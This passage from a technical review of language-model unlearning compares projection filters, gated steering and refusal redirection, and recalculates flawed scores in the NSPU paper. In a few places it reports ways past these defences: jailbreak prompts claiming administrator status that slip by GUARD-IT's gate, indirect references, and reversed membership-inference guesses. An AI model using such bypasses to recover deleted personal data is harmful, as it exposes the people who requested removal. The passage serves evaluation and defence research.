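The strength at stage ℓ is α = (2p − 1) × ℓ/5, or zero if this is negative, where p is a linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing forgotten from retained classes. A probe with 90% accuracy gives a strength of 0.48 at the third stage and 0.8 at the fifth. The strength increases with depth because early layers mostly compute features that all classes share.

DAMP reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero in every test. When a single Tiny ImageNet class was forgotten, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 53.4% to 52.8% in a ResNet-18 and from 54.9% to 50.4% in a small convolutional network. Simply masking the forgotten class's output score also reduced accuracy on that class to zero, with no loss on the retained classes. DAMP's advantage must therefore be its effect on internal representations, which Hatami and colleagues report are closer to those of a retrained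 model.

They also found that weaker projections left some accuracy on the forgotten class and stronger ones damaged the retained classes. DAMP's projection strengths near the output are far above NSPU's 0.01, but the two are only roughly comparable. DAMP assumes that a class's mean describes it well and that classes are mostly linearly separable. Facts about one person may not meet these assumptions.

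### The cost at run time

For d = 4,096, multiplying a hidden state by the dense filter matrix takes d² or about 16.8 million multiplications per token. It is much cheaper never to form that matrix and to compute

v′ = v − αU(Uᵀv)

from right to left. With k = 100, finding the 100 numbers Uᵀv takes 409,600 multiplications, and multiplying them by U takes another 409,600. The total of about 0.82 million is a twentieth of the dense cost. Storage also falls, from 16.8 million numbers to 0.41 million. The short form needs fewer multiplications whenever k is below d/2, or 2,048.

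Srivasthav P and colleagues describe the dense version, a single matrix–vector multiplication. It adds only about 0.24% to the roughly 7 billion multiplications a 7-billion-parameter model needs per token. However, their compute estimate for NSPU, 7.63 × 10¹⁶ operations for Llama-7B, covers only the preparation. Counting both additions and multiplications, the dense filter reaches that total after about 2.3 billion tokens, and the short form after 47 billion.

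### Always-on and conditional filters

NSPU's filter acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to the forget set. GUARD-IT first checks whether the prompt resembles the forget set and, if it doesn't, runs the model unchanged.

To prepare it, Turani and colleagues sort the forget documents into clusters with a small sentence encoder, a separate model that places texts on similar topics close together. They store the average hidden state at one layer for each cluster, and another average, r, for the retain set.

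When a prompt arrives, the encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster. Clusters with a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 count as active, and the method averages their stored vectors into p. It then removes what p shares with the retain average:

s = p − (pᵀr / ‖r‖²)r

It rescales s to the typical length of a hidden state, which gives ŝ, and edits each hidden state h at that layer:

h′ = (h − αŝ) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αŝ‖

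The last factor restores the original length. For example, if h = (3, 4), ŝ = (5, 0) and α = 0.2, the subtraction gives (2, 4), and rescaling to length 5 gives (2.24, 4.47).

Unlike a projection, this edit can change a hidden state that has no component along ŝ. For example, GUARD-IT turns (0, 5) into (−0.98, 4.90). Like the vector that *Nullify* adds, the edit can overshoot, which makes it stronger on forget questions but also more harmful when it is applied by mistake.

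#### What the gate contributes

In all six TOFU tests with Llama models, utility stayed within 0.01 of the unedited model's score. The forgetting score was between 0.53 and 0.68, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for the retrained reference. On the 1% forget set, forget quality was 0.77 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.92 for the 3-billion-parameter model, so neither differed significantly from the reference. On the 5% set, it was 0.0014 and 0.0043, well below the 0.05 threshold for a significant difference.

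Without the gate and the clusters, a single vector acted on every prompt. Utility in the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.60 to 0.00 on both forget sets, and much of its output was gibberish. The 3-billion-parameter model kept utility scores of 0.52 and 0.54. These results show how much of GUARD-IT's preserved utility depends on leaving most prompts alone, but they don't predict how NSPU behaves, because the experiment removed two components at once and used a steering vector instead of a projection.

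The gate alone does not produce the forgetting. Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the edit with an added instruction to refuse. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the forgetting score was 0.13 on the 1% set and 0.14 on the 5% set, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 with the edit. The score depends on the probability that the model assigns to the memorised answer, which the instruction left largely unchanged.

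#### Where it fails

The gate missed 14% of plain forget questions on the 5% set, and 26% when the experimenters put them inside jailbreak prompts, such as a claim to be the system administrator. The original model answers the questions that the gate misses. The encoder also receives only the user's input, so a prompt that refers to the forgotten person indirectly may get past the gate. An always-on filter avoids these misses because it applies to every prompt.

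A correct decision by the gate doesn't guarantee forgetting either. The edited 8-billion-parameter model still gave the memorised answer when asked about one fictional author's parents: a florist father and a game-developer mother.

The edit can also leave a detectable trace. It made the forget answers less probable than answers to questions the model had never seen. As a result, the AUC of four membership-inference attacks, which try to tell training examples from unseen text, fell from 1.00 (almost perfect separation) to about 0.25. Chance is 0.5, so an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse the guesses and reach about 0.75.

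Forgetting was also excessive on MUSE-News, where the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell to 0.7, far below the retrained reference's 33.1. The stored vectors also need protection because they come from the forget data.

### Deleting or redirecting

Instead of deleting a component, one can move the whole hidden state to a region where the model declines to answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, compute the vector

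r = μ_ref − μ_f

where μ_f is the average activation on the forget set and μ_ref the average on prompts the model already declines. These reference prompts are either harmful requests that trigger its safety training or questions about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary country. Adding r to every forget activation moves their average exactly to μ_ref. *Nullify* aims at a similar state, "I don't know", but leaves the weights unchanged.

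Redirection adds the same vector r to every forget activation. This moves their mean but keeps the differences between them, since (a₁ + r) − (a₂ + r) = a₁ − a₂ for any two forget activations a₁ and a₂. A filter built from centred PCA mainly shrinks those differences. Because redirection leaves all the details in the activations, it relies on later layers to produce a refusal when activations fall in the new region.

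LUNAR trains the shift into the output matrix of one feed-forward network, usually in a middle layer. *TULIP* writes this shift as c·r, where c sets its strength. The matrix is trained to produce shifted outputs on forget tokens and unchanged outputs on retain tokens, so LUNAR is conditional without a separate gate. This depends on the network's intermediate vectors differing enough between the two sets, because the same matrix handles both.

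Shen and colleagues measure the distance from an ideal model whose outputs share no words with the forget answers and reproduce the retain answers perfectly, so lower scores are better. On PISTOL, a benchmark that includes questions about invented contracts, LUNAR scored 7.8 with Llama2-7B. The best competing method scored 22.8 and a retrained model scored 34.1. On TOFU, LUNAR was only slightly better than that competing method, at 14.9 to 15.2.

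If a retrained model does badly on a score, that score doesn't measure closeness to a retrained model. When asked for the date of a contract that was not in its training data, the retrained model gave a made-up date, while the LUNAR model answered that it could not determine the date. The refusal is better for users but has a privacy drawback. If a model gives invented answers about most unknown contracts but declines to answer about one, the refusal reveals that someone asked for that contract to be removed.

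Shen and colleagues also tested whether information could bypass the edit. They redirected activations at three layers, then skipped those layers when running the model. The overlap with the forgotten answers (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.007 to 0.117 in Llama2-7B, and they attribute much of the rise to single matching words and lucky guesses between two options. The natural control is to skip the same layers in the original model. If that model also answers badly, the low score shows that recall depends on those layers, not that the edit is hard to bypass.

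Subtracting r again after the edited layer didn't restore the answers in Llama2-7B (0.000) and restored few in Qwen2-7B (0.160). The trained matrix only approximates the intended shift, so subtracting r doesn't return the activations to their original values. Storing Llama2-7B in 4 bits raised the overlap to 0.167, a larger effect than skipping layers had.

### Combining several deletion requests

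Deletion requests arrive over time, and applying one projection after another can bring back what an earlier one removed. Suppose the first request gives the direction u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and the second gives u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing u₁ from v = (5, 5, 5) leaves (0, 5, 5). Removing u₂ from that leaves (−2.4, 1.8, 5), which has a component along u₁ again.

Subtracting both projections from the original vector does worse. It gives (−4.2, −0.6, 5), because the part that the two directions share is subtracted twice.

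The remedy is to join the columns of all the U matrices into one matrix and find an orthonormal basis Q for their span, for example with QR decomposition. The filter is then I − αQQᵀ. In the example, Q has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the result at full strength is (0, 0, 5).

Weak filters need this step too. If 100 requests each add a filter with α = 0.01, an activation loses 1% of its component along a direction that belongs to only one request, but keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its component along a direction common to all of them. The common directions are most likely to encode sentence form and general topic, so the accumulated filter would mostly damage directions that the retain set also uses. With a joint basis, the component along each direction is reduced by 1% only once.

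Even with orthogonalising, the rank grows as requests are added. With k = 100 and no overlap, ten requests occupy 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions, and a vector unrelated to any of them has on average 24% of its squared length in the combined subspace. After 41 requests, the subspace is the whole space. Overlap slows the growth, but the directions that requests share are probably also shared with retain text.

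DAMP also orthogonalises its directions when it forgets several classes. When Hatami and colleagues used it to remove 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet at once, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 54.8% to 34.7% in the small convolutional network, but by only 1.2 points in the ResNet-18.

One could limit the rank by running PCA on all the forget data together. For uncentred data, this does not require keeping the old activations, because stacking the matrices ΣVᵀ from the separate decompositions and applying the SVD again gives the same directions as the full data. But if a new person contributes twenty samples to a set of 2,000, that person's directions may hold less than 1% of the variance, and the 95% rule can discard all of them. Keeping each request's own U avoids this and lets an operator withdraw one request by recomputing Q from the others.

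GUARD-IT re-clusters all the forget documents when a new request arrives. Turani and colleagues tested this by splitting TOFU's 5% forget set into ten parts and submitting them one at a time. GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and utility on the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.62 after six, eight and ten rounds, while eight of the sixteen combinations of weight-editing method and model size ended at zero.

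However, they measured forgetting on the entire 5% set each time. The clusters from six parts were the same as those from ten, so an unchanged score after six rounds means the method was already suppressing the four parts nobody had submitted yet. If those four parts concern other people, the edit is removing knowledge that no one has asked to have removed.

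## What the experiments with the filter found

Srivasthav P and colleagues report that NSPU beat five other unlearning methods on all four language models they tested. Their tables support a weaker conclusion. NSPU did much less damage than most of the other methods, but a large part of its lead comes from composite scores that contain errors or increase with damage to the retain set.

### Data, models and competing methods

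The retain set comes from TOFU and has 3,600 question-answer pairs. The forget set combines MuFU, the synthetic data in five domains, with questions from TOFU's own forget set. TOFU questions make up 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of its four versions. The mixing probably happened separately within each domain, since TOFU's forget set has only 400 pairs, enough to supply 75% of a 400-pair domain but not 75% of 2,000 pairs.

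The main results cover only the 5% version, and the paper gives results for the other versions only as charts for each domain. The 5% version should be the easiest, because Gemini wrote the other 95% of the questions and was told to make them unlike TOFU. A real deletion request concerns one person among many similar people, which is closer to the 75% version.

The four models are Llama-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-13B-Chat and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The competing methods all edit the weights. One is gradient ascent, and the other four work as follows:

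- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.
- KL minimisation combines gradient ascent with a penalty when the model's outputs on the retain set drift from those of the original model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a substitute answer to the memorised one.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the substitute and only makes the memorised answer less probable than it was in the original model.

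Srivasthav P and colleagues write that they used anonymised inputs for unlearning and the original questions for evaluation. It is unclear whether the competing methods also trained on anonymised text. If so, the comparison shows little about how well those methods work on the data they were designed for.

### The four scores

Each score combines forgetting with retention. The first uses perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every token of an answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Let F be the logarithm of the factor by which unlearning multiplies perplexity on the forget set, and R the same quantity for the retain set. The score is

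perplexity score = 2F / (FR + 1)

which is the harmonic mean of F and 1/R. The ROUGE score has a similar form, 2r / (fr + 1), where f and r are the shares of the original word overlap with the correct answers (ROUGE-L) that remain on the forget set and the retain set. The likelihood score uses the perplexity formula with the average loss per answer in place of perplexity.

The fourth score uses the truth ratio T, the likelihood of the correct answer divided by the average likelihood of several wrong ones:

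truth score = T_retain(after) / T_retain(before) + 1 − T_forget(after) / T_forget(before)

Srivasthav P and colleagues add the four scores to get an aggregate, and higher is meant to be better.

| Model | NSPU | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.073 | 1.765 (gradient difference) |
| Mistral-7B | 7.849 | 2.232 (gradient difference) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8.669 | 4.837 (NPO) |
| Llama-13B | 4.882 | 3.111 (DPO) |

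### Recalculating the perplexity score

For NSPU on Llama-7B, the table lists a forget gain (F) of 1.388, a retain cost (R) of 2.055 and a score of 1.067. But the formula gives 0.72 for these values, and gives 1.067 only if F is 2.055 and R is 1.388, so the two column headings must have been swapped. Switching them also reproduces the scores for the other models and methods, apart from rounding.

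With the columns swapped, the results are better for NSPU than they appear under the published headings, because perplexity rose more on the forget set than on the retain set. The factors below are recalculated from the swapped columns, and the last two columns are as published.

| Model | Forget perplexity | Retain perplexity | Forget overlap kept (f) | Retain overlap kept (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
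| Llama-7B | × 7.8 | × 4.0 | 0.705 | 0.581 |
| Mistral-7B | × 7.9 | × 0.92 | 0.542 | 0.876 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | × 7.4 | × 1.9 | 0.408 | 0.857 |
| Llama-13B | × 4.2 | × 3.2 | 0.518 | 0.817 |

The filter worked best on Mistral, where it greatly increased perplexity on the forget set and barely reduced performance on the retain set. In Llama-7B, the filter reduced word overlap more on the retain set than on the forget set, which is the opposite of what unlearning should do.

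Mistral's perplexity score of 4.995 makes up 64% of its aggregate. Retain perplexity fell slightly, which raises the score by making R negative (−0.084) and shrinking the denominator to 0.83. With R at zero, the same amount of forgetting would score 4.13. If R fell to −0.484, the denominator would be zero, and any further improvement on the retain set would make the score negative. This makes the measure unsuitable for comparing models or for adding to the three other scores.

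### What an unchanged model would score

A model that has unlearned nothing has F = 0 and so gets 0 for perplexity. It gets 1 for both the truth ratio and ROUGE.

The unchanged model's likelihood score should be 0 under the published formula, which takes logarithms, but the numbers in the table behave like plain ratios. One entry for gradient ascent on Llama-7B is 83.9. If this were a logarithm, the loss would have grown by a factor of about 10³⁶, but the perplexity columns show a factor of about 105. With plain ratios, the unchanged model scores 1, and its aggregate is 3.0.

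On both Llama-7B and Mistral, the best competing method scores below 3.0, which by this measure is worse than the unchanged model. NSPU's scores for truth ratio, ROUGE and likelihood on Llama-7B add up to 3.005, almost exactly what the unchanged model gets. Its advantage over the unchanged model therefore comes from its perplexity score of 1.067.

That score is weak evidence of selective forgetting. A model whose perplexity rose by a factor of 2.7 on both sets would have F = R = 1 and a perplexity score of 1.0 without forgetting anything selectively. NSPU's scores for Llama-7B (1.067) and Llama-13B (1.072) are barely higher.

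### Truth ratios below zero

OLMoE has the highest aggregate, which Srivasthav P and colleagues attribute to its mixture-of-experts design. But more than half of that aggregate comes from a truth score of 4.528. The forget part of this score is 1.548, which requires the truth ratio after unlearning to be −0.548 times the ratio before. This is impossible because a ratio of likelihoods can't be negative. The researchers may have used log-likelihoods somewhere in the calculation. NPO has the same problem, with forget parts of 1.156 on OLMoE and 1.115 on Llama-13B.

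It is also unclear which definition of the ratio the table uses. In the README for their released code, Srivasthav P and colleagues define it as the likelihood of wrong answers divided by that of the correct answer, the inverse of the definition in the paper. If the table uses the README's definition, the positive forget part for Llama-7B (0.498) means that correct answers became more likely relative to wrong ones. Gradient ascent's negative values would then indicate forgetting, although the aggregate counts them as failures.

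The row for NPO on Llama-13B also contains an addition error. The two parts of its truth score, 0.472 and 1.115, add up to 1.587, but the table gives 0.356. Using the correct sum raises NPO's aggregate from 2.686 to 3.917, which makes it the best competing method on that model and reduces NSPU's lead from 1.77 to 0.97. Even the corrected sum is unreliable, though, because 1.115 is itself an impossible value.

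### How strong the competition was

Gradient ascent made the models in these experiments unusable. On Llama-7B, it multiplied retain perplexity by about 10⁴⁵. KL minimisation includes a penalty that should prevent this, yet its results on Llama-7B match those of gradient ascent on every reported measure except the truth ratio, where they differ by 0.003. Either the penalty had almost no effect or the experimenters evaluated nearly the same model twice.

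Gradient ascent often does serious damage, but usually less than this. In *ShadowBench* (2026), it multiplied Qwen3-8B's perplexity by about 50 on the forget questions and by 2.6 on a general check of the model's abilities. For Llama-3-8B, the factors were about 19 billion and 12. *PrivUn* (2026) reports a case with very little general damage. On personal data from Enron emails and news, gradient ascent reduced the share of items retrievable by direct questions from 14.53% to 0.49%, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at 52.59% and two question-answering scores fell by less than a point. NPO left MMLU at 52.47%, though one question-answering score fell from 27.35 to 23.78. These experiments used different data and models, so they can't establish what NSPU's competitors should have scored, but they show that the collapse was avoidable.

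Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Srivasthav P and colleagues chose the filter strength separately for each model and each version of the forget set, in some cases to four decimal places. For the weight-editing methods, they report a single learning rate and batch size. It would be fairer to tune every method to the same loss on the retain set and then compare how much forgetting each one causes.

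### Why so weak a filter has so large an effect

The filter's strength for Llama-7B in these results is 0.0103, so it can change a hidden state by at most about 1% of its length. Yet perplexity on the forget set rose nearly eightfold. The two numbers are hard to reconcile if the filter sits just before the output, as Srivasthav P and colleagues say it does.

At that point, a model's score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the hidden state. Let c be the part of a token's score that comes through the forget subspace. The filter lowers the score by αc. The loss for the correct token can then rise by no more than α times the gap between its c and the smallest c of any other token. An eightfold rise in perplexity means that the average loss rose by 2.055, so the average gap must be at least

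2.055 / 0.0103 ≈ 200 points

The final normalisation step changes this only slightly, because it stretches existing differences by about 1%.

Score differences between tokens are usually in the tens, so a gap of 200 is possible only if the rest of the hidden state cancels most of it. The same calculation gives at least 207 points for Mistral and 126 for Llama-13B, but only 24 for OLMoE, whose strength is 0.085. The OLMoE result therefore looks plausible, while the other three need an explanation.

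Srivasthav P and colleagues don't discuss this, but there are several possible causes:

- **A large shared component.** If U contains a direction along which all activations are very large, removing 1% of it can exceed the normal differences between texts. Later computation would still have to be very sensitive to that direction.
- **Columns of U that are not of length 1.** If the code scales each column to length 7, UUᵀ becomes 49 times larger, and a nominal strength of 0.0103 acts like 0.5.
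- **The misprinted filter.** The formula in the appendix contains an extra factor, the activation itself. Code that followed it would have a strength that depended on the size of each activation.
- **A mismatch in the baseline.** If the original and filtered models differed in prompt format, numerical precision or training, perplexity could rise on both sets for reasons unrelated to the filter. This would not easily explain Mistral, whose retain perplexity fell.

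Two other results suggest different sizes for the edit. MMLU accuracy rose slightly in three of the four models after NSPU, which is more consistent with a very small edit than with a fourfold rise in retain perplexity, although multiple-choice tests are fairly insensitive to perplexity. But a plot of Mistral's last-layer activations shows the filtered forget-set states separated "by a large margin" from the originals, while the retain-set states moved only a little. A 1% change could produce this margin if all the forget states share a large component, but a constant shift alone would move both sets equally.

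Running the released code could settle the question. If the filter works as the paper describes, the length of the change for any input is at most α times the length of the original activation. With α set to zero, perplexity should exactly match the original model's.

### How well the original models knew the answers

The tables give only changes relative to the original models, so they don't show directly how much those models knew about the forget set. A rough estimate is possible because perplexity and likelihood both depend on the average loss. Let L be Llama-7B's average loss on the forget answers before unlearning. Gradient ascent added 110.1 to it according to the perplexity column and multiplied it by 49.7 according to the likelihood column. Therefore

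L + 110.1 = 49.7L

and L is about 2.3. This corresponds to a typical probability of only 10% per token, or a perplexity of about 10. The other methods' results on the same model give values of L between 1.5 and 2.2. The estimate is imprecise because one column averages over tokens and the other over answers.

Llama-7B may never have learned many of the facts that NSPU is supposed to have removed from it. A model that has memorised a set of answers should have a much lower loss on them than Llama-7B had. In *ShadowBench*, the unedited Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 2.5 on the forget questions. Many of the tokens in MuFU's answers are easy to predict because the answers often repeat words from the question, such as "The employee ID for", so Llama-7B must have been even less certain about the identifiers than its average loss suggests.

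### Sample answers and invented identifiers

The paper shows four questions from the forget set with the correct answers and the filtered model's answers. Asked for Lena Petrova's employee ID, which is LP-54321, the model answered #E-789012 and added that this could be used to access her personnel records. It also made up an agreement number for Clara Moreau and a company identifier for Chen Wei. Srivasthav P and colleagues count all of these as successful unlearning. They do not show the original model's answers, so it may have invented identifiers too.

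The fourth answer is less clearly a success. The correct fingerprint for Elena Popescu's encryption key and the model's answer are

| | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Correct | 9C0D 1E2F 3A4B 5C6D 7E8F 9A0B 1C2D 3E4F |
| Filtered model | 1E2F 3A4B 5C6D 7E8F 9A0B 1C2D 3E4F 5A6B |

with the model's letters capitalised for comparison. The answer contains seven of the eight correct blocks, each one place too early. Srivasthav P and colleagues classify it as an incorrect fingerprint and therefore a success.

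This fingerprint follows a simple pattern, so seven correct blocks are weaker evidence that the model memorized it than they would be for a real fingerprint, which is effectively random. The digits count upwards from 9 through 0 and 1, while the letters run from C to F and start again at A. The model's last block, 5A6B, is the next one in the sequence. The pattern repeats after 15 blocks, so someone who knew it and started at a random block would have a one in five chance of getting at least seven of the eight blocks right. The model may therefore have either memorized the fingerprint or guessed it, and a comparison with a model trained without the forget set would help to show which.

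Invented identifiers can arguably count as forgetting. A model that has never seen a person's employee number may also make one up, as the retrained model did with contract dates in the LUNAR experiments, so an invented number is a normal result if the aim is to match a retrained model. It is still bad for users, and possibly for the person concerned, because the model presents false information about that person as fact. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats such answers as a fault of cautious unlearning methods, and its own method includes a training objective that discourages fabricated completions. Answering "I don't know" avoids the false claim but has the same privacy drawback as LUNAR's refusals.

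Srivasthav P and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. It agreed with human graders 84% to 100% of the time on forget answers and 72% to 92% of the time on retain answers. This supports the grading, but a wrong answer still counts as forgetting even if the original model didn't know the right one.

The filtered model made small errors on the retain examples. When asked who influenced one fictional author, it correctly named Roald Dahl and Lewis Carroll but wrongly added J.K. Rowling. It also said a book had won the "Prix Goncourt" instead of the fictional "Prix Goncourt de Littérature Historique". Here too, we would need the original model's answers to tell whether the filter caused the errors.

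### The separation score

To test privacy, Srivasthav P and colleagues compare average losses on three sets: the retain set (M_R), the forget set (M_F) and 400 new questions on unrelated topics, which serve as text the model has never seen (M_N). Their separation score is

|M_R − M_F| / (|M_R − M_F| + |M_N − M_F|)

The score is close to 1 when the model treats forget questions like unseen text and differently from the retain set. NSPU averaged 0.773 over the four models, while gradient ascent and KL minimisation both averaged 0.688. On OLMoE, these two methods scored 0.765, higher than NSPU's 0.742.

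A model can score high without unlearning anything. MuFU questions differ from TOFU questions by design, so the loss on the two sets probably differed before any unlearning. Suppose the original Llama-7B had a loss of 1.3 on the retain set and 2.3 on the forget set, in line with rough estimates from the tables, and 2.5 on the unseen text, which is a made-up value. Its score would be 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.83, the same as NSPU's score on that model. The paper gives no separation scores for the original models. A model that can no longer produce sensible text can also score well, as gradient ascent did with 0.798 on Llama-7B.

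Average losses also give little information about individual people. An attacker who wants to know whether one person's record was in the training data checks the loss on that record, and some forget questions could have a very low loss even if the average matches that of unseen text.

### Rephrased questions and partial answers

Srivasthav P and colleagues tried three ways of getting the forgotten answers back. They paraphrased the questions, added related facts from the same person's profile, or added the first few tokens of the correct answer. For the second test, Gemini selected three questions for each person and enriched them with information from the other seventeen. The aggregates were:

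| Model | Plain questions | Paraphrased | Added facts | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.073 | 4.431 | 4.216 | 4.120 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.849 | 5.344 | 5.710 | 5.574 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8.669 | 6.841 | 6.828 | 6.315 |
| Llama-13B | 4.882 | 4.482 | 5.935 | 6.072 |

The NSPU paper concludes that NSPU is robust because its aggregate scores under attack are still higher than those of the competing methods. But the competing methods' scores come from tests without an attack, and the comparison doesn't measure how much of the forgotten material the attack recovered.

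The word overlap on the forget set is more informative. With a partial answer in the prompt, Llama-13B's overlap rose from 52% to 89% of the original model's, so the model again produced much of the correct answers' wording. Its aggregate nevertheless rose from 4.882 to 6.072, mainly because the truth ratio on the retain set more than doubled. The overlap rose from 41% to 63% on OLMoE and hardly changed on Llama-7B and Mistral. Some of the increase may come from the model repeating the added tokens, and the opening words of an answer often contain nothing private.

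Paraphrasing the questions didn't raise the overlap much on any model, and on Mistral the overlap fell from 54% to 39%. This is modest evidence for NSPU, since unlearned knowledge commonly returns when someone rewords a question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks miss many such cases. The perplexity results are harder to interpret. On Llama-7B, forget perplexity rose 47-fold with paraphrased questions, compared with 7.8-fold with the original wording, and retain perplexity rose sevenfold instead of fourfold. Perhaps the experimenters divided by the original model's perplexity on the unparaphrased questions, in which case part of the rise comes from the new wording.

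### What the method costs

Srivasthav P and colleagues say NSPU needs at least ten times less computation than other unlearning methods. Their own table gives smaller savings for Llama-7B:

| Method | Operations | Relative to NSPU |
|---|---|---|
| NSPU | 7.63 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Gradient ascent, KL minimisation | 1.29 × 10¹⁷ | 1.7 |
| Gradient difference, DPO, NPO | 5.16 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 |

Some of the figures for other models are clearly wrong. Gradient ascent reportedly takes a tenth as many operations on Mistral as on Llama-7B, though both have about 7 billion parameters. It reportedly takes ten thousand times as many on Llama-13B as on Llama-7B, though Llama-13B is less than twice as large.

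NSPU's remaining advantage over gradient ascent depends on the estimate's assumption of 512 tokens per sample for the competing methods but 128 for NSPU. MuFU's answers have at most 20 words, so 128 is more realistic for all the methods. At 128 tokens, gradient ascent takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than half of NSPU's total.

Nearly all of the compute NSPU uses goes to running the language model on the public texts that train the aligner, which an operator needs to do only once per model. Each later request requires a pass over the anonymised forget set, which takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations for 2,000 samples. At equal text lengths, this is a ninth of the compute that gradient ascent uses. The claim of a tenfold saving is therefore roughly right for repeated requests, as long as the operator doesn't test many strengths each time, because each one adds another pass over the forget and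 retain questions. The published estimate leaves out the pass over the forget set, the SVD, and the small amount of compute the filter adds for every token the model processes afterwards.

The paper also claims that NSPU takes a million times less computation than retraining, where retraining means repeating all of Llama-7B's training on 2 trillion tokens. TOFU's reference model requires only fine-tuning on the 3,600 retain pairs. By the paper's method of calculation, five rounds of this fine-tuning would take 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations at 512 tokens per sample, about five times as many as NSPU, or 9.7 × 10¹⁶ at 128 tokens, about 1.3 times as many.

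Retraining a reference model was thus feasible, and Srivasthav P and colleagues name such a model as their ideal, but they don't report scores for one. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), which also avoids using the forget set, reports how much the unlearned model differs from a retrained one in accuracy on the forget set and in the success of a membership-inference attack.

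### Stated limits and missing controls

Srivasthav P and colleagues list several limitations of NSPU. It requires access to the model's internals, so they restrict it to open-source models, although a company could apply it to its own models. Results depend on how much the forget and retain data overlap. The aligner needs suitable public training data, and all the tests of forgetting use synthetic profiles. They also acknowledge the errors on retain questions and leave them to future work.

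The paper doesn't report two controls that would help identify what produces the results. One is a filter with the same rank and strength but random directions, which would show whether the choice of forget subspace matters. The other is a filter built from the true activations, which would show how much the aligner's errors degrade the results. There also seems to be no independent replication so far.

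## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A filter that lowers the score on forget questions may have removed the knowledge, or it may have disrupted the model more generally. An operator can tell the two apart with a series of tests, starting with those that need only the filter and a set of questions and ending with those that need a fine-tuning run.

### Random subspaces of the same rank

The easiest test is to replace U with another d-by-k matrix of orthonormal columns and repeat the same questions. The replacement can have random columns, or it can use components k + 1 to 2k from the same SVD, which also come from the forget set but capture less variance. If the filter works because of the top PCA directions, U should cause clearly more forgetting than either replacement at the same loss on the retain set.

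Comparing the forget-subspace filter with a random-subspace filter at equal strength is unfair because the random filter changes the activation much less. Suppose k is 100 and the forget subspace holds 95% of an activation's squared length. A random subspace of the same rank in 4,096 dimensions holds about 2.4%, so the random filter needs 6.2 times the strength to change the activation by the same length. It needs a strength of 0.062 to match the forget filter at 0.01, and would need a strength above 1 to match it beyond about 0.16. Running each filter at several strengths and plotting forgetting against damage gives a better comparison.

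In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) made such a comparison on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. They used WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for cyberattacks, as the forget topic and MMLU to measure general ability. At each of three layers, they took the 64 autoencoder features most active on forget text relative to retain text and turned their directions into an orthonormal basis. They then trained small additions to the weights that shrink the hidden states' projection onto this basis, so the experiment tests the choice of subspace but not projection at inference time.

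| Suppressed subspace (rank 64) | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random autoencoder features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Selected features | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Chance on WMDP-Cyber is 25%. Random directions produced about two thirds of the drop, and random features produced nearly four fifths. The selected features lowered the score by 5.5 points more than random directions did (95% interval 3.1 to 7.9), but they also lowered MMLU by 1.9 points more. At two settings where both subspaces left MMLU at 62.7%, the advantage of the selected features shrank to 1.2 points, and the interval included zero. Seo and Kim found this pair of settings only after looking at the test results, so the comparison is descriptive rather than a proper matched test.

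Weaker suppression with three training seeds gave the selected features no advantage over random directions (41.2% against 41.1%). One later run with a newly trained autoencoder did favour the selected features (40.2% against 42.6% at about the same MMLU score), but it used a single seed, and only 72% of the model's written answers were valid, compared with 88% for the random directions.

A mismatch between selection and suppression may explain part of this. A feature is active only when a hidden state points in its direction, while a squared projection also counts hidden states that point the opposite way. In the early and middle stages of generation, the selected features were more active on forget text, but retain text had more squared length along their directions. Suppressing those directions therefore affected retain text more. One can check any U for this problem before building the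 filter by comparing the average ‖Uᵀh‖² on the two sets.

The operator also has to read what the model writes. In the strong setting of the table, Seo and Kim got empty responses to 91% of 100 WMDP-Cyber questions with the selected features and 90% with random directions, compared with none from the original model. The multiple-choice score does not show this because it only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Their combined probability had a median of 98% in the original model and 0.2% after suppression. For 24 of the 100 questions, the score counted a correct answer although the model wrote nothing.

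### The retrained reference as the target

An unlearned model should behave like a model retrained without the forget set, which would still guess some answers correctly, so a low score on that set is not enough. TOFU tests for this by computing the truth ratio for each forget question on both models and comparing the two sets of values.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then looks for the threshold at which the shares of values below it differ most between the two models. Call this largest difference D. Forget quality is the p-value of D. With n questions and a small p-value, it is approximately

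p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

A model passes if p is above a chosen limit, usually 0.05 or 0.1, and its utility is close to the reference's.

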